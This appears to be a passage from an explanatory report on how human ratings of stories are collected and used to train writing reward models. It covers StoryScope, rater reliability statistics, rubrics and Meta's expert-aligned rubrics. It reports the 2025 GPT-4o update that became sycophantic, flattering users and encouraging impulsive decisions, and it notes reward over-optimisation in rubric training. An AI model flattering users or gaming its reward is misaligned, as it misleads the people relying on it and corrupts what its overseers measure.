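|---|---|---|
| The narrator explains the theme | 77% | 52% |
| Physical sensations convey emotion | 81% | 38% |
| The story names emotions explicitly | 8% | 29% |
| There are no subplots | 79% | 57% |
| The ending brings understanding or acceptance | 47% | 27% |
| The protagonist is morally ambivalent | 38% | 59% |

Opening B of Ruth's story shows two of these habits when tears fill her eyes and she then understands that grief is only love with nowhere to go. The habits also extend beyond phrasing. After Russell and colleagues had a model rewrite clichés and overblown passages in 278 stories, a classifier that ignored style could still distinguish those stories from human ones almost as well as before.

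The AI stories were also less varied. Human stories lay on average 22% further from the centre of their group. The researchers also report that fewer stories in the collection resembled the human ones, but this comparison is less fair because five out of six stories came from AI models, and each AI story had four others written by models from the same prompt. An AI story would therefore tend to have more similar stories in the collection even if no single model were repetitive. *Residual Cross-Model Narrative Convergence under Shared Prompts* (2026) adds that automatic measures of variety may miss differences that human readers would notice.

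StoryScope doesn't show that preference training caused any of this, because it includes no versions of the models from before that training. All five models may have learned from similar books and websites, or from each other's output. The human stories had also been edited, and their authors were not working from a summary written by a language model. Someone given a short premise may write a tidier story than someone who invents their own.

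The growth in length in the RLMR experiment is better evidence of cause and effect, because Liao and colleagues started from the same model each time and changed only the reward. The answers became much longer when the model had only a writing reward. They did not measure over-explained themes or bodily emotion. Researchers could settle whether preference training causes these traits by measuring StoryScope's features in one model's stories before and after preference training, and in stories from a version given the same amount of training on example texts instead.

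### When users' approval became a reward

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the new version was too sycophantic, flattering users, endorsing their doubts, fuelling their anger and encouraging impulsive decisions.

One of the update's changes was an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI had found these ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment is that the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping the model from becoming too agreeable. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, so the case doesn't show what effect the ratings would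 have had alone.

The tests before release mostly looked good. OpenAI gave the model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it, judging by their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between answers and how they used ChatGPT. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and later called this the wrong decision.

The same difficulty arises when the people who supply a writing reward also judge the result. The thumbs ratings were part of both the training and the test, so a model that had learned to win approval would do well on the test. The experts noticed a problem because they were doing more than reporting whether they liked an answer. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, but has since added one to its release process.

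The timing of ratings may also matter. OpenAI said in an earlier statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and produced answers that were "overly supportive but disingenuous". A user can enjoy praise for a business plan and regret it a month later, but the thumbs-up records only the first reaction. People also usually rate stories straight after reading them, before they know whether they will remember them.

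### Would stories trained to move people become sentimental?

RLMR and RLCS both used rewards for overall preference. Neither trained a model on ratings of emotional resonance or relatability and then tested whether new readers found its stories more moving or closer to their own lives. The GPT-4o case is about conversation, where pleasing a user is different from moving a reader. Any prediction about the effects of training on ratings of resonance or relatability is therefore an inference from related evidence.

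Optimising against the scores would probably produce more stock emotional cues, because a reward model learns from features that recur across many pairs of texts. Tears, deathbeds and reconciliations appear in thousands of stories, so even a slight preference for them would show up clearly in the data. A specific detail, such as a lasagne marked "Ruth, Tuesday", may appear in only one story, and its effect depends on other details that the reward model would have to understand. Learning to add a bonus for tears is much easier. Most raters would probably be lay readers, and lay readers in the comparison by Chakrabarty and colleagues did not penalise the clichéd passages that experts rejected.

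If tears and deathbeds don't move raters, the reward model will instead learn to score them lower. The winning stories in LitBench often had an unexpected twist, which suggests that some large audiences reward surprise. If a developer kept collecting ratings during training, stock cues might also lose their appeal as raters saw them repeatedly.

The likely risk of optimising for relatability is generic stories. If more raters have been through a painful break-up than have cleared out a dead parent's house, training will make stories about break-ups more common, and Maria will get fewer stories like Ruth's.

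To test these predictions, researchers could train one copy of a model on answers to "Which moved you more?" and another on answers to "Which is better written?", using the same stories and raters. New readers, who didn't know which copy had written which story, could then read several stories by each, because a fifth deathbed scene may be much less moving than the first. A few weeks later, researchers could ask these readers which stories they still remembered and whether they still found them moving.

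## What makes ratings more reliable, and does the writing improve?

Raters tend to be more consistent when they compare texts than when they score them one at a time, and an average of many judgements varies less than a single one. Researchers can also screen raters, discard doubtful answers or replace a broad question with a checklist. Most tests of these methods measure only the ratings, so there is little evidence that they lead to better writing.

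### Scores, pairs and best-worst choices

Two raters who feel the same way about a text may give it different scores, such as 79 and 62 on a scale from 0 to 100. Mohammad and Bravo-Marquez (2017), in *Emotion Intensities in Tweets*, avoided this problem with best-worst choices. They collected 7,097 tweets expressing anger, fear, joy or sadness and showed them to raters in sets of four. Raters picked the tweet in each set whose author felt the emotion most strongly and the one whose author felt it least.

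Each tweet appeared in eight sets, and three people judged every set, so each tweet received 24 judgements. Its score is the share of times raters picked it as the strongest minus the share of times they picked it as the weakest. If they picked a tweet as strongest 9 times and weakest 3 times, it scores 9/24 − 3/24, or 0.25, on a scale from −1 to 1.

The researchers then randomly divided the judgements of each set into two groups, scored the tweets separately from each group, and correlated the scores. This correlation, called split-half reliability, averaged 0.80 for anger, 0.85 for fear and sadness, and 0.88 for joy. An ordinary agreement measure would mislead here, because raters should disagree about which of two equally angry tweets is angrier, and their disagreement correctly gives the two tweets similar scores.

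Much of this reliability comes from the number of judgements. Each half contains about 12 judgements per tweet, and by the Spearman-Brown formula a reliability of 0.85 for 12 implies about 0.32 for one. That is still twice the 0.15 for empathy in HANNA, but the task was easier. The researchers searched for tweets using words of very different strength, such as "miffed" and "fury", and they asked what the author felt, not what the reader felt. Both halves also used the same sets of four tweets. If a fairly calm tweet appeared mostly beside calmer ones, its score would be too high in both halves, and the correlation between the halves wouldn't reveal the error.

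The study didn't test a rating scale on the same tweets, but Mohammad and Bravo-Marquez cite a direct comparison by Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), which found best-worst choices more reliable than scales. They note that language researchers had so far used the method only for words and short phrases. Stories take much longer to read, and with the same design, people would have to read each one 24 times. HANNA's empathy score would also need 24 raters to reach 0.80. Best-worst choices might give a more reliable result for the same amount of reading, but people would still have to read a lot.

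Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, compared scores with pairwise choices, though their experts judged Chinese paintings, not prose. For each of three kinds of painting, five experts scored 50 works from 1 to 5 on five qualities, including composition and "artistic conception", and also compared the works in pairs. The researchers turned each expert's answers into a ranking and measured how closely the rankings matched using Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no overall agreement to 1 for identical rankings. The experts agreed more in their pairwise choices, where W averaged 0.795, than in their scores, where it averaged 0.697. These figures imply average correlations between two experts' rankings of about 0.74 and 0.62, respectively.

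The advantage of pairwise choices tended to be larger for more subjective qualities, such as artistic conception, so they may help with rating emotional resonance. But each expert's pairwise ranking used about 24 comparisons per painting, while the score-based ranking used only one score per painting. Zhao and colleagues report that the advantage remained when they equalised the number of judgements.

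Cost is a bigger obstacle, because the experts made 45,900 comparisons but gave only 3,750 scores. By the Spearman-Brown formula, if nine experts each scored every painting once, their average would be about as reliable as the five experts' comparisons, with only 6,750 scores. This rough estimate assumes that the extra experts would be as consistent as the first five. Still, a developer with a limited budget may do better to hire more raters than to switch from scores to comparisons.

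Pairwise choices give only an order, so Zhao and colleagues took paintings whose scores the experts agreed on, treated them as fixed points, and placed the other paintings around them. A developer could do the same with a few well-known stories.

For text, Zhao and colleagues cite Song and colleagues, who found that people judging machine translations agreed more when they compared them side by side than when they marked errors in each one. They also cite Bansal and colleagues, who found that the same people's ratings and rankings conflicted on a substantial fraction of items. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people may choose A over B but give B the higher number. Changing the format can therefore change which text people prefer, as well as how consistently they prefer it.

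None of this involved training a writing model, but Zhao and colleagues did train an image model to score paintings, using its own judgements as training data. Its scores had an average rank correlation with the experts' scores of 0.56 when it learned from its direct scores and 0.71 when it learned from scores based on its comparisons. The experts' reference scores were also based partly on comparisons, which may have favoured the second method. This suggests that comparisons can produce a better reward model, but it doesn't show that optimising against that model would produce better work.

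### Choosing and training the raters

The simplest way to make ratings more reliable is to have more people rate each pair of texts. If each rater picks the wrong text 20% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of three is wrong about 10% of the time. But the same money would pay for one rating each on three times as many pairs. For training, the extra pairs may be more useful, because a reward model can average out mistakes across many similar texts. Extra ratings per pair are more useful in a test set, where a wrong label counts a reward model's correct choice as an error.

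Developers can also exclude careless raters. Mohammad and Bravo-Marquez answered about 5% of their questions themselves and mixed them in with the rest. If two tweets were both reasonable picks, they accepted either. They told raters immediately about any wrong answer to these questions. If a rater's accuracy on them fell below 70%, they stopped that rater from continuing and discarded all of the rater's answers.

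Testing raters on questions with known answers works less well for "Which story moved you more?", because researchers can't know the right answer. If they used their own reactions as the standard, Maria might fail the test because she cried at Ruth's story and they didn't. The remaining raters would then agree more because they reacted like the researchers.

Training raters has similar risks. A short session with examples could have shown Anna and Tom whether a 5 for empathy means understanding a character or sharing her feelings. That would have removed a misunderstanding without changing their tastes. But if the trainer presents a particular story as an example of a 5, raters may also learn to prefer stories like it. The five students who rated the Persian texts had a calibration session, but the ICC for a single rater's emotion scores was still only about 0.12. No untrained group scored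 the same texts, so we can't tell whether the session helped.

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend building checks into the dataset, such as repeated or reworded items, so that researchers can exclude or downweight answers that reflect no preference. These checks reduce the number of new texts that raters can judge for the same money. Letting raters say "I don't know" may also help, since the distribution of survey answers changes dramatically when people have that option.

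### What is lost when developers discard weak preferences?

After quality checks, *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* had 673 choices between two chatbot answers, plus 148 ties. It used only the 291 "much better" choices to develop and test its reward model, because people had repeated those more often than their "slightly better" choices.

Discarding the other 382 choices, those marked "slightly better", removed more than half the data and about a third of the information, assuming that changed answers are all random slips. Under that assumption, a chance e of a slip multiplies the information in a choice by (1 − 2e)², which equals twice the retest rate minus one. This factor is 0.48 for the "much better" choices and 0.17 for the "slightly better" ones. Giving the discarded choices less weight would have kept some of their information, although the retest rates come from only ten people and are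 too uncertain to set the weights exactly.

The reward model predicted 72.8% of the clear choices, compared with 59.6% for an LLM judge. If the reward model guessed at random on the 382 weaker choices, its accuracy on all 673 would be about 60%.

Removing choices that one reader feels unsure about is different from removing pairs that readers disagree about. Suppose Maria strongly prefers the story about Ruth's father and Tom strongly prefers one about a break-up. Filtering by strength of preference would keep both choices, while filtering by agreement would drop the pair, along with the evidence that Maria and Tom want different things.

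The second kind of filter can make a dataset look much more reliable without improving any of the ratings. Suppose that in half the pairs 90% of readers prefer the same text, that in the other half readers are evenly split, and that every reader would always repeat the same choice. Two readers agree on 82% of the pairs in the first half and 50% in the second, for an average of 66% and a kappa of 0.32. If the developer drops the evenly split pairs, kappa doubles to 0.64. But a reward model trained on the remaining pairs learns nothing about the choices where taste matters most.

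### Asking raters for more than a choice

Asking readers to mark the text would show whether they disliked Opening B's tears, its final metaphor or the whole idea, which a vote against it doesn't show. For *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (2025), expert writers marked problem passages in 150 news articles and 100 answers to questions. "Slop" is a dismissive name for low-quality AI writing, and people differed over whether a given text was slop. The marks helped to explain their verdicts by showing which qualities, such as coherence and relevance, contributed most. The importance of each quality varied with the kind of text, so marks on news articles may be a poor guide to fiction.

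An editor could go further and rewrite the passage. Suppose she cuts the first sentence of Opening B and ends the second at "tears filled her eyes". The two versions now share most of their words, so a reward model trained to prefer the edited one has fewer irrelevant differences to learn from than with two unrelated openings. The writing model can also learn by imitating the edited version.

But edits are slow to collect, and each one reflects a single editor's taste. Another editor might have kept the line about grief and cut the tears. If editors mostly shorten texts, the reward model may just learn to prefer short ones. To test whether the edits are improvements, other readers could choose between the two versions without knowing which is the original. Asking them about a new story would test whether the reward model had learned more than a preference for cuts.

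Developers can also break a judgement into a checklist, called a rubric. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) presents this as a middle ground between rewards that a program can check and rankings based on people's preferences. An LLM judge marks the text on each criterion, and the reward combines the marks, often as a weighted sum. For Ruth's story, the criteria might be that the objects in the house reveal something about her father and that the ending avoids explaining the theme.

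The criteria can come from people's choices. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, a language model read ten comparisons at a time, including which answer the person chose, and proposed ten criteria that might explain the choices. Merging duplicates after five rounds left 12 criteria in one experiment. A regression then weighted the criteria to best fit the choices. The developer can inspect these weights and might notice, for instance, that long answers get a bonus, which is much harder to see in an ordinary reward model.

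Rubrics don't prevent over-optimisation. In September 2026, Scale Labs warned that in rubric-based training, the judge's scores can keep rising while true quality falls. Its proposed remedy, rubric dropout, is named after dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of a neural network during training so that the network can't depend too heavily on any of them.

### Meta's expert-aligned rubrics

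Meta has tested whether better rubrics lead to better writing. Its researchers removed a section, such as the introduction, from published computer-science papers and asked language models to write a replacement of about the same length. According to Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026), LLM judges preferred the replacement to the original in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on which models wrote and judged. When the judges used a rubric that GPT-5.6 had written for each task, the replacement scored higher every time.

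The researchers assumed that the experts' sections were better and that the rubrics were at fault for rewarding broad coverage and penalising deliberate omissions. They revised the instructions for writing rubrics until the expert sections scored higher. Over seven rounds, the experts' average score on papers set aside for checking went from 4.2 points below the model's to 2.76 points above it. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3.5-27B, a mid-sized open model, against the new rubrics.

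| Task | Rubric score before training | After training | Blind human comparisons with the untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sections of papers | not given | 9.6 | 16 wins, 2 losses |
| Stories | 2.8 | 8.2 | 19 wins, 1 loss |
| Wikipedia articles | 2.7 | 4.0 | none given |

Human writing scores 10 on these scales. The figure for papers comes from the one of three rubrics on which the model did worst.

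Jason Weston, one of the researchers, claimed that the team had "solved the AI slop problem". Novaknown points out that the human evidence for this consists of 38 judgements, 18 of which came from the researchers rating sections of their own papers.

Luck is still an unlikely explanation for these results. If the judgements are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the trained model's win rate is about 67% to 97% for papers and 76% to 99% for stories. The larger problem is that readers compared the trained model only with its untrained version, which had an obvious fault in the paper-writing task, where it often tried to summarise the whole paper in the introduction. Beating that version doesn't show that the trained model writes nearly as well as a human author or better than other current models. Those comparisons rely on the rubric scores, and the researchers acknowledge that the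 rubrics may still be biased towards their model.

The rubrics may also have a weakness that Xia and colleagues found in their first story reward model. A rubric can favour published authors over language models by rewarding any feature that distinguishes their writing, even one that readers don't care about. A different model judged the writing during training than for the final scores, which came from GPT-5.6, but this wouldn't remove such a bias because both judges used rubrics made the same way.

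Meta later included the method in *Aligning Autoresearch*, which presents rubrics aligned with human experts as a way to improve how research agents communicate. For fiction, a more convincing test would have many readers from outside the project compare the trained model's stories with published ones. Asking them which story moved them more would also help measure emotional resonance, which a general preference doesn't measure.

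### Rewards for divided audiences

If readers want different things, more reliable averages won't satisfy them all. A distributional reward model gives each text an average and a spread instead of a single score. In one version, the chance that a reader prefers A to B is

Φ((m_A − m_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²)),

where m is a text's average, s is its spread and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages differ by 1 and both spreads are 0.5, the model predicts that A wins 92% of the time. If both spreads are 2, it predicts only 64%.

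A developer could use such a model to choose stories that some readers love, by ranking stories on the score that the most enthusiastic fifth of readers would give. The story that 30% of readers rated 10 and the rest rated 4 would then rank above the one that everybody rated 5.

This method needs no information about individual readers, so one judgement from each can be enough. But without that information, the model's predictions don't show which readers would love the story, or whether a wide spread of scores comes from differences in taste or from rating mistakes. For instance, the diffusion reward model often predicted two peaks in the scores for chatbot answers that raters had scored almost alike.

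A personalised reward model scores a text for a particular reader. One way to build one is to train it on each reader's past choices, but this takes many choices. Suppose Maria prefers quiet endings to dramatic ones 65% of the time. In ten comparisons, there is about a 25% chance that she will pick the quiet ending no more than five times, which would give the model no sign of her preference. With 90 comparisons, the chance that she picks it no more than half the time is well below 1%. *LiteraryTaste* had 90 training choices per reader, but its test sets were small, so the personal models' apparent advantage over a model of the majority's taste may be due to chance. A preference that depends on the subject or the narrator would take even more data to learn.

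The other way is to give the reward model information about the reader. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants supplied a profile and described recent events in their lives, and the model used the nine entries most relevant to each request. The researchers tested it on people who weren't in the training data, so it needed no ratings from a new reader. But it used the same weights for everyone, so it had learned how people in general want a chatbot to use information about them rather than what each person likes.

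This approach could work well for relatability, because knowing that Maria has cleared out her father's house should help predict whether she will recognise herself in Ruth. It could also encourage a model to put too much of Maria's life into the story. When the researchers told chatbots to use personal information wherever possible, people preferred the personalised answer in 34.6% of comparisons and the impersonal one in 49.3%. With ordinary instructions, the figures were 38.7% and 41.9%. People may be more tolerant of personal details in a story, but these results are a reason to test whether readers like being written about before rewarding a model for it.

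Ghafouri and colleagues argue that researchers should first check whether people have stable preferences for a model to learn. If a rater would choose differently next week, a model fitted closely to today's choices will mostly reflect the rater's mood that day.

### Does agreement come at the cost of validity?

Asking raters an easier question can raise agreement. Raters who disagree about how moving a story is will nearly all agree about whether somebody dies in it. Many of the remedies above carry some risk of substituting an easier question for the original one. A training session may teach raters to look for particular features, and a rubric replaces their overall response with a list of things to check.

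Meta's first rubrics may have made LLM judges more consistent but less accurate. Without a rubric, the judges disagreed somewhat about whether the expert or the model had written the better section. With a standard rubric, they chose the model's section every time. If the researchers were right that the experts' sections were better, all of those judgements were wrong.

The reply is that an unreliable score can't be valid either. If a rater's errors are random, then

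correlation of the score with the quality = c × √reliability,

where c is the correlation that a perfectly reliable version of the score would have with the quality we want to measure. HANNA's empathy scores have a reliability of about 0.15 for one rater. Even if the question were ideal, a single score could have a correlation of at most √0.15, or 0.39, with the quality it stands for.

The table compares three questions as measures of how moving readers find a story on average. The first question's reliability is HANNA's figure for empathy, and the other values are invented.

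| Question | Reliability for one rater | c | Correlation with one rater | With three raters | With ten raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How moving is the story? | 0.15 | 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| Does it use specific, personal details? | 0.50 | 0.6 | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| Does somebody die? | 0.95 | 0.3 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

With one rater per story, asking about details measures emotional resonance better than asking about resonance directly. With three raters, the two questions are about equally good, and with ten, the direct question is clearly better. Adding raters hardly improves the measurement from the question about deaths. A narrower question can therefore be a sensible choice when ratings are scarce, if somebody has checked how closely the answers track what readers feel.

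That check has to use stories like the ones training will produce. A writing model rewarded for specific details may fill Ruth's story with labelled objects, and every rater would still agree that the details are specific and personal.
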